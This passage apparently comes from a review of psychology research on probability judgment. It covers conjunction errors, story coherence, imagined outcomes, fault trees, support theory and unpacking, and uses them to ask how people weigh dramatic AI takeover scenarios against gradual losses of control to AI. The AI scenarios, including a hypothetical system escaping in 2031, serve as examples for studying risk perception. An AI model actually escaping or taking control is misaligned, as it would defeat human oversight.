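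These problems, like the Linda problem, pair a typical detail with an odd one. In *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022) studied outcomes that require two steps in succession, which are closer to a scenario. They asked 84 lung specialists about a patient with a small growth in the lung. A biopsy will find cancer only if the growth is cancerous and the biopsy detects it. They also asked 131 obstetricians about a baby lying in a position that usually has to change before a vaginal birth is possible. The baby must first turn, and the delivery must then succeed.

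Of the 215 physicians, 78.1% gave the whole sequence a probability at least as high as that of one of its steps. This count includes ties, which are also wrong unless the other step is certain, so it is not directly comparable with Tversky and Kahneman's figures. About 12% rated the sequence as more likely than either step. The average estimates for the sequence were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the physicians' own estimates for the two steps implied. Arkes and colleagues doubt that representativeness is responsible, because neither step was unusual for the patient. They think it more likely that the physicians didn't know the multiplication rule or didn't recognise that it applied.

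One group of obstetricians estimated the probability of each of the two steps before that of the whole sequence. This order had halved the errors in the health-survey problem but barely helped here. In this group, 70.3% made the error, compared with 74.6% of those who estimated the sequence first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians with more years since their medical degree did no better. Only one of the 215 physicians gave the sequence a probability exactly equal to the product of their own two estimates.

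## Do causal explanations and vivid images raise judged probability?

In the conjunction experiments, the longer description always made an extra claim. Other psychologists kept the claims the same but changed the order of the evidence, asked people to imagine or explain a single outcome, or described the facts in livelier language. People learned nothing new about the event, so any change in their answers must come from how they thought about it. However, only some of these experiments asked for a probability, and many recorded verdicts, attitudes or ratings of plausibility.

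### The same evidence in a different order

Witnesses at a trial rarely describe events in order, and they leave gaps, especially about what people wanted and felt. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, proposed that jurors assemble a story in which causes and motives connect the events, then choose the verdict that best matches it. According to this "story model", jurors base their decision on this story rather than on the evidence itself.

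In earlier interviews, Pennington and Hastie had found that jurors who chose different verdicts told different stories about the same evidence. In a memory test, people tended to "recognise" sentences from the story that fit their own verdict, even sentences they had never heard. Neither result showed that the story came before the verdict, because a juror might settle on a verdict and then make up a story to justify it.

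In one experiment, 130 college students listened to a recording of 100 sentences from a real murder trial. Half the sentences supported the prosecution, and half supported the defendant's claim of self-defence. Each side's sentences came either in the order the events had happened (story order) or in the order the witnesses had mentioned them (witness order). Every student heard the same sentences, with the prosecution's first, and then chose between murder and not guilty. The table shows the share who chose murder.

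| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Rearranging the sentences alone raised the conviction rate from 31% to 78%. When both sides used the same kind of order, the rates were close, so story order helped whichever side used it.

Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than the other students, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie acknowledged that they had not predicted this. They had expected a juror who found two stories coherent to be less sure of either. People may feel confident because they have understood a case, even a close one.

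Participants in this experiment gave yes-or-no verdicts and did not estimate the probability that the defendant was guilty. A small change in belief can change many verdicts if many jurors are close to convicting. Suppose half the jurors think guilt is 88% likely and will convict only above 90%. Raising their estimates by three percentage points would raise the conviction rate by 50 points.

The experiment also did not test the effect of motives or conflict, since these were the same in both versions. Chronological order makes any evidence easier to follow, so it might help a dull account of economic changes as much as an account of a murder.

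The theory behind the experiment has more to do with plot. Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, divide a story's coherence into consistency, plausibility and completeness. Consistency is freedom from contradiction, and plausibility is how well the story matches what usually happens. Their "coherence" is broader than narrative coherence because it includes plausibility, so a juror who relies on it is often reasoning well. Completeness is closer to a preference for plot. In their view, a story is less complete and less convincing if links between its episodes are missing or depend on coincidence. Beliefs about motives, plans and intentions supply those links.

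If people judge an account of gradual loss of control to AI the way jurors judge an account of a crime, they should find it incomplete, because it has causes at every step but few intentions. This prediction may not hold for forecasters of economic and political change. They have less reason to look for intentions than jurors do, because the law defines many crimes partly by what the accused intended.

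### Imagining and explaining an outcome

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Another 93 students imagined a college football team having a good or a bad season. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but imagining a season did not have this effect on predictions of the team's record.

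Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because people form causal connections leading to it. Some of Carroll's students explained the outcome as well as imagining it, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. Carroll therefore attributed the effect to availability, meaning that an event is easier to imagine once people have already imagined it. But people who picture a Carter victory may think of reasons for it without being asked, so this comparison can't rule out causal thinking.

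Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, measured in percentage terms how explaining an outcome affects its judged probability. In early summer 1993, they recruited 115 people who knew and cared about baseball and gave them all the same information about the seven teams in one division. Some participants then explained in writing how the Montreal Expos might finish first, and some of these went on to explain how another team might. All participants estimated the probability that the Expos would finish first.

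| What participants explained | Average probability of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| An Expos win | 68.6% |
| An Expos win, then a St. Louis Cardinals win | 45.3% |
| An Expos win, then a Chicago Cubs win | 51.4% |
| An Expos win, then a win by another team of their choice | 45.1% |
| An Expos win, then a Florida Marlins win | 64.5% |

Explaining an Expos win raised the average estimate by almost 23 percentage points. Explaining another team's win as well removed most or all of this increase if that team had a realistic chance. It made little difference when the other team was the Marlins, who were in their first season and whom few people expected to do well. Hirt and Markman think that a believable alternative makes people notice how uncertain the result is, whereas failing to explain an unlikely one leaves their first expectation unchanged.

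Even the people who explained nothing probably overestimated the Expos' chances. They gave the Expos 46%, but on average they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies about as high and considered four other teams fairly plausible. Giving the Phillies 46% as well would have left only 8% for the other five teams. Asking about one outcome may raise its judged probability even when no one has explained how it could happen.

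More knowledgeable fans were less affected. Among fans who explained only an Expos win, those who scored higher on a baseball quiz gave lower estimates (a correlation of −0.41). Hirt and Markman found a similar pattern in another experiment. Expertise may therefore weaken the effect of explaining. But baseball fans see a team win the division every year, and no researcher has seen an AI catastrophe, so the finding may not apply to AI researchers.

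In a further experiment, 307 students looked for a link between taking risks and succeeding as a firefighter, using evidence that favored neither a positive nor a negative link. They rated the link from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive). The average was 8.2 among students who explained nothing, 5.9 among those who explained why risk-takers might do worse, and 10.1 among those who explained why they might do better. Students who explained two possibilities gave roughly the same ratings as those who explained none, regardless of which two they explained or in what order. When these students gave reasons for their ratings, they mentioned possibilities they had not explained about as often as the ones they had. They seem to have reconsidered the whole question rather than just averaged two explanations.

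In an experiment by Hoch, which Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) describe, people listed reasons why a future event might happen and reasons why it might not. The side they considered first had more influence on their judgments.

Reasons can also change how a probability feels even when the number stays the same. Flugstad and Windschitl (2003) showed people a doctor's estimate for a hypothetical operation. Those who saw positive reasons for the estimate were more optimistic than those who saw negative reasons for the same estimate. Likewise, a report that puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% might worry readers more or less depending on the reasons it gives for the figure.

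People gave a higher probability to whatever they had just explained, whether that was an Expos win or a link between caution and firefighting, so these results don't show a bias towards dramatic outcomes as such. Someone who spent an hour explaining how humans could gradually lose control to AI might well raise their estimate of that too. The effect would favour takeover scenarios only if people explain them more often, or find them easier to explain. The Marlins result suggests that someone who has already explained a takeover in detail might not lower their estimate after considering a gradual alternative they find far-fetched.

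### Events that are hard to picture

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. But subscribing is not a probability judgment, and imagining cable may have made these homeowners want it more without changing what they expected.

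In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked what happens when people try to imagine an event and find it difficult. If people judge likelihood by how easily they can picture an event, struggling to imagine it should make it seem less likely than if they had never tried.

In one experiment, researchers told students that an invented disease was spreading on their campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture (low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches), and others read about symptoms that were hard to picture (a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver). Some only read the description, while others also tried to imagine having the disease. Compared with only reading, imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely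 to catch the disease, and trying to imagine the hard ones made them think it less likely.

This is the closest laboratory parallel to a researcher discounting an AI catastrophe that has no plot. Like the inflamed liver, a gradual loss of control is mostly out of sight, and a person who tries to picture it may find nothing definite to imagine. If they take that difficulty as a sign that the scenario is unlikely, they will underrate it for a reason unrelated to the evidence. Asking people to imagine a neglected danger, which sounds like a sensible way to get them to take it seriously, could then make them neglect it more.

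But the parallel is imperfect. Both diseases had the same plot, in which a student falls ill, so the experiment varied how easily people could picture the event, not how much it resembled a story. Students also judged their own chance of illness rather than the fate of a society. Finally, the reduction in judged probability depended on trying to imagine the symptoms, so the experiment would not explain why a researcher who never tries to picture a gradual catastrophe might neglect it.

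Difficulty explaining an outcome is sometimes useful information. Baseball fans who struggled to explain a Marlins win had a good reason, because the Marlins were a new team and new teams usually lose. Similarly, someone who can't describe how a gradual loss of control would become permanent may have found a real weakness in the argument, but someone who can describe each step and just can't picture it has not.

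Research on heart disease supports the idea that people use difficulty as a cue. Schwarz (2005) compares a man who thinks of three things he does that raise his risk with a man who thinks of eight. The second man has more evidence that he is at risk, but eight are hard to think of, and the effort can make him feel safer. In an experiment by Schwarz and Alexander Rothman, men with no family history of heart disease showed this pattern, but men with a family history felt more at risk after listing eight. When a question matters more to people, they may attend to what they thought of instead of how hard it was. AI experts might therefore resist the effect better than Sherman and colleagues' students did, but neither experiment included them.

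### Picturing the same event again and again

People who study catastrophes for a living return to the same scenarios for years, so the effects of imagining a scenario repeatedly may be more relevant to them than the effects of imagining it once.

In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 university students imagine events that might happen to them within five years. Each event combined a person, a place and an object from the student's own life, and had to be positive, negative or neutral. The next day, the students imagined half the events once and the other half four times, then rated each event's plausibility on a five-point scale.

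In *Coming to Grips With the Past*, De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) used almost the same procedure for past events. Students recalled events from their lives and imagined how each could have gone differently. A student who had missed a film because a friend's credit card failed might imagine the card working. The researchers analysed data from 30 students. The table shows the average plausibility ratings in both studies.

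| Imagined event | Pictured once | Pictured four times |
|---|---|---|
| Future, positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Future, negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Future, neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Past with a better outcome | 2.89 | 2.59 |
| Past with a worse outcome | 3.02 | 2.86 |
| Past with a neutral change | 3.93 | 3.86 |

Repeatedly imagining emotional future events made them seem more plausible. The small rise for neutral events could easily be due to chance. Imagined alternatives to past events became less plausible overall, even though students found them easier to picture and more detailed after four attempts. Being easier to picture and more detailed therefore doesn't always make an event more believable, which is a problem for any account that relies on availability alone.

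De Brigard and colleagues suggest that people compare an altered past with what really happened, and notice more of what would have had to be different each time they imagine it. People can't make this comparison for a future event. If this explanation is right, rehearsing an AI takeover could make it seem more plausible, while rehearsing how a past nuclear false alarm might have led to war could make that war seem less plausible. Both studies concerned small events in students' own lives, so applying them to experts judging catastrophes is a guess.

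The difference between emotional and neutral events is the closest these studies come to showing a preference for drama. At first, students rated negative events as less plausible than neutral ones. This is consistent with the answers of half of them, who were asked about the next five years and expected 18% of their daily experiences to be negative and 44% to be neutral. After four repetitions, the difference in plausibility had disappeared. If an expert rehearsed a frightening scenario and a dull one equally often, the frightening one might similarly gain more plausibility. Szpunar and Schacter measured plausibility because they worried that probability ratings for such specific events would all be close to zero. An expert could likewise come to find a takeover more plausible and still give it a very low probability.

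### Borrowed memories of a new danger

Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, so anyone picturing one must use other material. In *Imagining the Future*, Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2024) studied how people judge risks they have never experienced, and they mention the arrival of AI as one source of such risks. They propose that people simulate a new event by recalling experiences that seem similar, even from unrelated parts of life. Other memories can make the event harder to simulate.

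In a 2020 survey about COVID-19, 4,525 Americans estimated on average that 8.6% of infected people would die. The median estimate was 3.3%, while scientists put the figure at about 0.68%. Respondents who had been in hospital for something other than COVID in the past year gave an average estimate of 11.8%, compared with 7.9% for everyone else. The third of respondents who gave the highest estimates of how many Americans have red hair also gave higher estimates of COVID deaths than the lowest third (12.2% against 7.0%). Fear can't explain why people overestimate red hair, so some people probably give high estimates for any rare thing that a question brings to mind.

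Unexpectedly, younger people gave higher estimates of their own risk of dying from COVID than older people did. People aged 18 to 30 put their chance of dying if infected at 8% on average, when it was about 0.01%. Those over 68 put theirs at 3.6%, when it was about 4.7%. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that older people's memories of surviving many other troubles make it harder for them to picture dying from COVID.

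Survey correlations can't show that memories caused the estimates, so the researchers also ran an experiment on the risk of a severe cyberattack. Reminding people of a past experience raised their estimates more if they considered it similar to a cyberattack. The reminder also weakened the influence of their other experiences. Bostrom's good-story bias would work in much the same way if people draw on films as they do on their own memories. These studies concentrated on people's own experiences and didn't test whether people use films this way.

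Imagining a danger can also make a risk estimate more accurate, so an estimate that rises afterward is not necessarily worse. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes a 2021 finding by Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues that people perceived pandemic risks more accurately when they combined facts with imagined consequences. In a related study, imagining a personal scenario raised the perceived risk of viral transmission selectively among older adults, the group that underestimated its own risk of death in Bordalo and colleagues' surveys.

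### Vivid wording and absorbing stories

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found only weak support for the idea that colourful language persuades better than dull language. Concrete wording and pictures seldom made the same information more influential. Case histories of individuals did tend to have more influence than statistics, but besides being more vivid, a case history also includes a person, a sequence of events and often a cause.

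The results of later comparisons between stories and statistics depend on what researchers measure. Zebregs and colleagues (2015) pooled 15 studies of health messages and found that statistics had more influence than stories on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Freling and colleagues (2014) consider a patient choosing between a preventive medicine backed by good statistical evidence and one backed only by hearsay and anecdotes. They report evidence against the common-sense view that people rely more on statistics when the disease is a serious threat to them. However, a frightened patient might choose the medicine backed by anecdotes without believing that it is more likely to work.

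Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) studied transportation, their term for a reader's absorption in a story. In one story, a psychiatric patient stabs a young girl to death in a shopping mall. More absorbed readers agreed more with views the story supported, such as restricting the freedom of psychiatric patients. Presenting the story as fact or as fiction made little difference, which resembles Yudkowsky's idea that people generalise from fictional evidence. But absorption depended largely on the reader, and people who already hold such views may become absorbed more easily. Wanting to restrict patients' freedom is also a policy attitude, which a person can adopt without changing their estimate of how often patients attack anyone.

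After watching a film about a machine uprising, someone may support stricter AI regulation because they now think about the danger more often, or because extinction seems more terrible to them, even if they don't consider it any more likely than before. A survey that finds stronger support for regulation after the film would therefore not show that the film had distorted anyone's forecast.

### Which features of a story affect probability?

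| Feature | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Evidence in chronological order | Changed verdicts; no one estimated a probability |
| Imagining an outcome | Usually raised its judged likelihood |
| Explaining an outcome | Raised its probability by almost 23 percentage points in the baseball study |
| Difficulty picturing an event | Lowered its judged likelihood when people tried |
| Emotional tone, with repetition | Raised the plausibility of future events; probability not measured |
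| Vivid wording | Weak effects on judgments and attitudes |
| Absorption in a story | Associated with agreement with the story's views |

The measured effects on judged likelihood come from what people do with a scenario, such as picturing it, and people can do these things with a scenario that has no plot. For example, a writer could make a gradual loss of control easier to picture, without adding a villain or a decisive battle, by describing one family whose letters to officials get more polite and less substantive replies each year.

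Motive is the story element that has been tested most directly. In Tversky and Kahneman's murder problem, stating a motive made a killing seem more likely. None of the experiments on imagining and explaining compared otherwise identical outcomes with and without an open conflict, a turning point or an ending.

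## What happens to possibilities that nobody describes?

In the experiments on imagining and explaining, people judged outcomes that a researcher had described to them. Outcomes that nobody describes also have some probability. People can allow for them by giving enough weight to the catch-all category, "all other ways", but they tend to give it too little. Experts do this even on subjects they know well.

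### A car that won't start

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to estimate the risk of failures that have rarely or never happened, such as a leak from buried nuclear waste. The diagram divides a failure into its possible causes, and each cause into more specific ones. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978 that tested whether people notice what a fault tree leaves out.

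Researchers showed college students a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. Some students saw six main causes and others saw only three of the six, but every diagram also included "all other problems". The researchers warned both groups that the main causes probably didn't cover every possibility. Each student then divided 100 starting failures among the causes on their own diagram. The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

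| Share of starting failures | Students, full diagram | Students, short diagram | Mechanics, full diagram | Mechanics, short diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39.0% | not shown | 38.1% | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 21.5% |

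Students with the short diagram put 14% in the last row, when they should have put 46.8% (the 7.8% plus the 39% for the three missing causes). The mechanics put 21.5%, when they should have put 44.1%.

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. The difference appears bigger in their figures, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems" and the students only 16%. But only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, though they still adjusted too little.

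Ignorance can't explain the mechanics' answers. Those who saw the ignition system on their diagram attributed a quarter of all failures to it, and those whose diagram omitted it surely knew that ignitions fail. An AI researcher who has read a lot about gradual loss of control might likewise give it little weight in a survey that describes other catastrophes and leaves this one under "other".

Because the car had already failed to start, the shares had to add up to 100, so any share people didn't give to the catch-all went to the causes still on the diagram. In a second study, people also judged how likely a car was to fail to start. Those who had seen a short diagram gave lower estimates than those who had seen the full one. Leaving causes out can therefore raise people's estimates for the listed causes and lower their estimate of the total. Both studies compared groups' answers with each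 other, not with repair records, so they can't show which answers were more accurate.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: the missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure where a category ends and file a missing cause under one that is listed (ambiguity), or they may trust the diagram to include everything important (credibility). That trust is often reasonable. If a respected institute lists five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, a reader has some reason to think it didn't leave out the most likely one.

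The way a diagram groups causes affects people's judgments more than how much detail it gives about each. Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw only the name of a cause judged it about as troublesome as people who saw its full details. But when the researchers presented one set of problems as two branches instead of one, people attributed about 30% more failures to it. If the same holds for AI risks, a one-line mention of gradual loss of control, without any story, could restore much of the weight it loses when it is left out. A list with three kinds of takeover and one kind of gradual decline would shift answers towards takeover.

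### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula for the judged probability that A is true and not B, when exactly one of them must be:

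P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for description A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. That impression may come from statistics, from how easily examples come to mind, or from how well someone fits a stereotype. If the support is 3 for A and 1 for B, the judged probability of A is 75%.

Unpacking means listing the separate ways an event could happen, and the theory assumes that it never reduces support. Koehler and colleagues use the example of homicide, which either an acquaintance or a stranger must have committed:

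s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance) + s(homicide by a stranger)

All three expressions cover the same deaths. The longer description can have more support because it reminds people of cases they would have missed or draws their attention to cases they already had in mind. "All other ways" names no cases, so its support is usually less than the combined support of the possibilities it includes.

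Koehler and colleagues also asked what determines the size of this shortfall. They multiply the combined support of the alternatives by a discount factor w, which is 1 if the person gives them full weight and 0 if the person ignores them. In their model, w shrinks as the support for the main possibility grows:

w = 1 − b × s(A), where b is a positive constant

The idea is that someone with strong evidence for one answer is less inclined to consider the others one by one. Suppose a person is judging how an AI catastrophe would come about, b is 0.1, and three routes other than takeover each have a support of 1. If takeover has a support of 2, then w is 0.8 and the other routes count as 2.4 instead of 3. The judged probability of takeover is 2/4.4, or 45%, compared with 40% if the alternatives got full weight. If takeover has a support of 5, w falls to 0.5, and the judged probability is 77%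 instead of 63%. In this invented case, stronger support for takeover raises its judged probability both directly and by making the person think less about the other routes.

To test the model, 115 students and staff at Stanford University read about college students majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. They learned one course that each student had taken, then judged the probability of each major separately. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but only 7 of the 115 people had totals that low. Totals were higher for courses that suit most social scientists, such as statistics, than for courses that suit few of them, such as modern physics. Evidence that fitted all four majors raised the estimates for all four, although it did not help distinguish them.

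This effect, like the effect of explaining an outcome, applies to dull scenarios as well as dramatic ones. AI takeover gains an advantage only if questions mention it more often, or if its actors and motives make it seem more likely than the evidence warrants.

### Diagnoses missing from the list

Physicians make the same error about patients. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, while the second group gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The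 average for gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the long one. Doctors know that appendicitis causes pain in that spot, so these doctors, like the mechanics, were neglecting something familiar.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, as a second experiment shows. At Tel Aviv University, 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old man in hospital after a heart attack. Each judged one of four outcomes, and the average estimates were:

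- dying in hospital: 14%
- leaving hospital but dying within a year: 26%
- living for one to ten years: 55%
- living for more than ten years: 69%

These probabilities add up to 164%. Physicians know that a man who survives a heart attack might live for five more years, but they gave too much weight to the period they were asked about and too little to the others. They also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they are less likely to have taken the question as a hint that its outcome was probable.

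The excess disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Medical students judged either the man's chance of surviving his stay in hospital or his chance of dying there, and the averages were 78% and 21%. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that people overrate the outcomes a question specifies, rather than any outcome they are asked to judge. "The patient will die in hospital" also specifies the alternative, because there is only one. By the same reasoning, estimates for "humanity loses control to AI" and "humanity keeps control" might add up to about 100%. Estimates for six different routes to losing control, however, could add up to far more than the estimate for losing control by any route.

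The wording also affected what people chose to do. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. When the case mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four more serious conditions.

### When examples lower the estimate

Under support theory, unpacking an event can raise its judged probability or leave it unchanged, but not lower it. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that unpacking can lower it. Naming typical examples didn't change people's estimates, but naming atypical ones reduced them. In one case, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

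*Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reported an earlier version of this result with 162 students in England and the United States. One problem described Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Some students read "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and others read "horses or some other types of pets". Across the problems, the average estimate was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 44.6% with an untypical one such as horses. When students had only memorised the untypical examples beforehand and the question didn't mention them, the average was 55%, so having an example in mind was not enough to lower the estimate.

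Sloman and colleagues explain this by supposing that people interpret a broad category narrowly. If the question gives no examples, people think of the category's typical members. If it names unusual members, people think of those instead. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, summarizes this work and notes that unusual examples lower the estimate if their support is weak and raise it if their support is strong.

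People may also sometimes average the examples when they ought to add them. Adding a possibility can't make "one or the other" less likely, yet in an experiment that Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski cite, people found more support for "Linda is a journalist" than for "Linda is a journalist or a realtor". Including the unlikely occupation, realtor, lowered the support they saw for the whole statement. The three researchers suggest that people average when they judge by resemblance and add when they think about frequencies.

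Someone who wants AI researchers to take plotless scenarios seriously could easily get the opposite result. Suppose most people picture a takeover when they think of an AI catastrophe. A question about "a catastrophe caused by falling wage taxes, the loss of human skills, or anything else involving AI" might lead researchers to picture taxes and skills instead. If they find those routes far-fetched, they will give a lower probability than they would have given to "a catastrophe caused by AI". Researchers who know good arguments for the slow routes might give a higher one. This prediction is extrapolated from experiments about pets and diseases, none of which used AI scenarios.

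Experts may still be prone to some versions of the problem. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which unpacking often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. A longer description is harder to take in, and people treated that difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable. A specialist in gradual loss of control already knows the ways it could happen, so listing them might only make the question harder to read.

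The choice of examples also affects people's estimates. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai compared similar examples with varied ones in four experiments with 1,115 people in total. One problem asked how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" in the next month. A second version named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki instead. Overall, people gave higher probabilities when the examples were varied, perhaps because three Eastern European cities bring few other places to mind. Experts might therefore give the catch-all a lower probability when the listed routes to catastrophe are all economic than when they also include a political route and a military one.

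All these studies of examples asked for a single estimate of the whole event. When people estimate each possibility separately, the total is usually too high, as it was in Tel Aviv. But Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, describe conditions in which the total is too low. If one group judges how likely it is that alcohol freezes at a higher temperature than petrol, and another group judges the reverse, their average estimates add up to less than 100%. Most people know almost nothing that supports either answer, and they may be in the same position with unfamiliar routes to an AI catastrophe.

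### One dramatic path and twenty dull ones

People also misjudge combined chances when no story is involved. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble put back before the next draw. Two of the bets had the same chances as Yudkowsky's examples of seven events: 48% for seven reds in a row from a bag that was 90% red, and 52% for at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red. The third was an even bet on a single draw. Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the even bet, and the even bet to at least one red, which is the reverse of ranking the bets by their chances of winning. The usual explanation is that people start from the chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and adjust too little.

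Marbles have no motives or turning points, so having many unlikely causes could be enough by itself to make a person underrate a catastrophe. Such catastrophes often lack a plot as well, so it wouldn't be clear which feature was responsible for an expert's low estimate.

Small chances also add up over time. Slovic and colleagues calculate that an American of that period had about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of dying in a car accident on any one trip, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disabling injury. Over 50 years and about 40,000 trips, the chance of death rises to 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury to 33%. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime risk were more favourable to seat belts than people who considered a single trip, though the study did not measure their estimates of the risk.

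An invented example shows how neglecting the catch-all can distort a judgment about AI. Suppose that one dramatic path to catastrophe has a probability of 2%, twenty dull paths have a probability of 0.3% each, and no two paths can both happen. The dull paths add up to 6%, so the total risk is 8%. A researcher who compares the paths one at a time will rightly put the dramatic one first, because it is nearly seven times as likely as any dull one, even though the dull paths together make up three quarters of the risk.

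Now suppose someone describes only the dramatic path and groups the rest under "all other ways". The mechanics gave their catch-all about half of what they should have, so let its support be 3 instead of 6. Support is 2 for the dramatic path and 92 for no catastrophe. The three supports add up to 97, and dividing each by 97 gives the judged probabilities.

| | Dramatic path | Dull paths together | No catastrophe | Dramatic path's share of the risk |
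|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2% | 6% | 92% | 25% |
| With a neglected catch-all | 2.1% | 3.1% | 94.8% | 40% |

Most of the probability that the dull paths lose goes to "no catastrophe", and hardly any goes to the dramatic path. This person is too calm about AI overall, like Ben in the earlier invented example, and also greatly overestimates the dramatic path's share of the danger. Someone who used a stepwise argument about the dramatic path alone to estimate the total risk would put it at 2%.

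Describing all twenty paths could produce the opposite error. Many people are reluctant to assign less than 1% to something they have just spent time considering. If they give each dull path 1%, the total is 20%, more than three times the correct figure of about 6%, and a longer list would raise it further. Adding the probabilities also works only if the paths exclude one another. Overlap hardly matters for twenty independent paths at 0.3% each, since the chance that at least one happens is 5.8%, but it would matter a great deal if several entries were the same path under different names.

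### Dull dangers that everyone can name

Listing a dull danger doesn't guarantee that people will give it enough weight. In a study that Slovic and colleagues describe, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, estimated how many people in the United States die each year from each of 40 causes. The researchers named every cause, so participants didn't have to think of any themselves. They still judged that accidents kill about as many people as diseases, although diseases kill about 15 times as many.

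Part of this comes from a general tendency to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. That tendency would narrow the gap between two causes but would not reverse their order, and people did reverse some. They estimated that homicide killed about 5,600 people a year and diabetes 1,500, when the actual figures were about 18,900 and 39,000. Slovic and colleagues describe the overrated causes as dramatic and sensational, and the underrated ones as unspectacular events that kill one person at a time. The pattern has exceptions, such as lightning, which was among the most underrated causes.

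Newspapers showed a similar bias. Over a year, two American newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates of how many die from each cause followed the number of deaths the newspapers reported, even after the researchers controlled for the true figures. This is close to the process Bostrom proposed, with news in place of films. But as Slovic and colleagues acknowledge, newspapers may also print what their readers already care about.

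The people in that study were not specialists in causes of death. For experts, Slovic and colleagues offer examples instead of an experiment. They think one reason experts miss paths to disaster is that they are slow to detect harm that builds up gradually. People had long counted mining accidents among the harms of burning coal, but scientists took much longer to discover that acid rain was damaging lakes and forests. This example resembles an accumulative AI scenario more closely than anything in the laboratory does, but it is a single case that they chose to illustrate the point.

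## When is a scenario's coherence a good reason to believe it?

People rely on coherence in everyday life and in science, and they often seem right to do so, although psychologists often treat trust in coherent accounts as a source of error. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, compare two sets of studies. In the first, three studies report that glaciers are melting, sea levels are rising and the sea surface is getting warmer. In the second, the glaciers are also melting, but sea levels are falling and the sea surface temperature hardly changes. The first set seems more plausible because its findings fit together. If this reasoning is sound for glaciers, it might also be sound for an AI scenario.

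### "Something like this will happen"

People who write detailed scenarios rarely expect events to follow them exactly. A story in which one company's system escapes in March 2031 may just be a way to make a general claim about AI systems easier to grasp. A reader who finds the story likely could then defend their judgment as follows:

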